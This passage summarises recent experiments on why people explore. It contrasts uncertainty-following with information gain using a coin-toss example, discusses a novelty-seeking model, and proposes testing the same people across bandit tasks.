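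Other recent experiments compare different reasons for exploring. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) found that people's choices followed uncertainty more closely than they followed expected information gain. The two can differ a lot. Suppose one coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and another either 55% or 45% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely for each coin. We are equally unsure which way each coin leans, but one toss of the first is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information, and one toss of the second only 0.007 bits. Someone who follows uncertainty will soon learn which way the first coin leans and then spend a long time tossing the second, even though each toss teaches them very little. People in the experiment similarly kept returning to the options that were harder to learn about.

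In 2025, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* compared agents that sought novelty, information gain or surprise with one that had no extra motive to explore. The novelty-seeking agent was by far the most probable model for most people, and the agent seeking information gain came second. This is evidence against the idea that people explore mainly to learn as much as possible, since something can be new without being informative. But none of the four agents was a Bayes-optimal planner, so the comparison doesn't show how well one would have fit people's behavior.

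Testing the same people on several tasks would make it harder to explain any behaviour by choosing a convenient prior. In 2025, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality and psychiatric assessments* tested the same people on three common bandit tasks, including the horizon task. A similar experiment could infer each person's prior and discount factor from one task, then predict their choices in the others without refitting. The results would support the optimal policy only if its predictions were more accurate than the one-step planner's, particularly in games where a single try can't change the player's preference.
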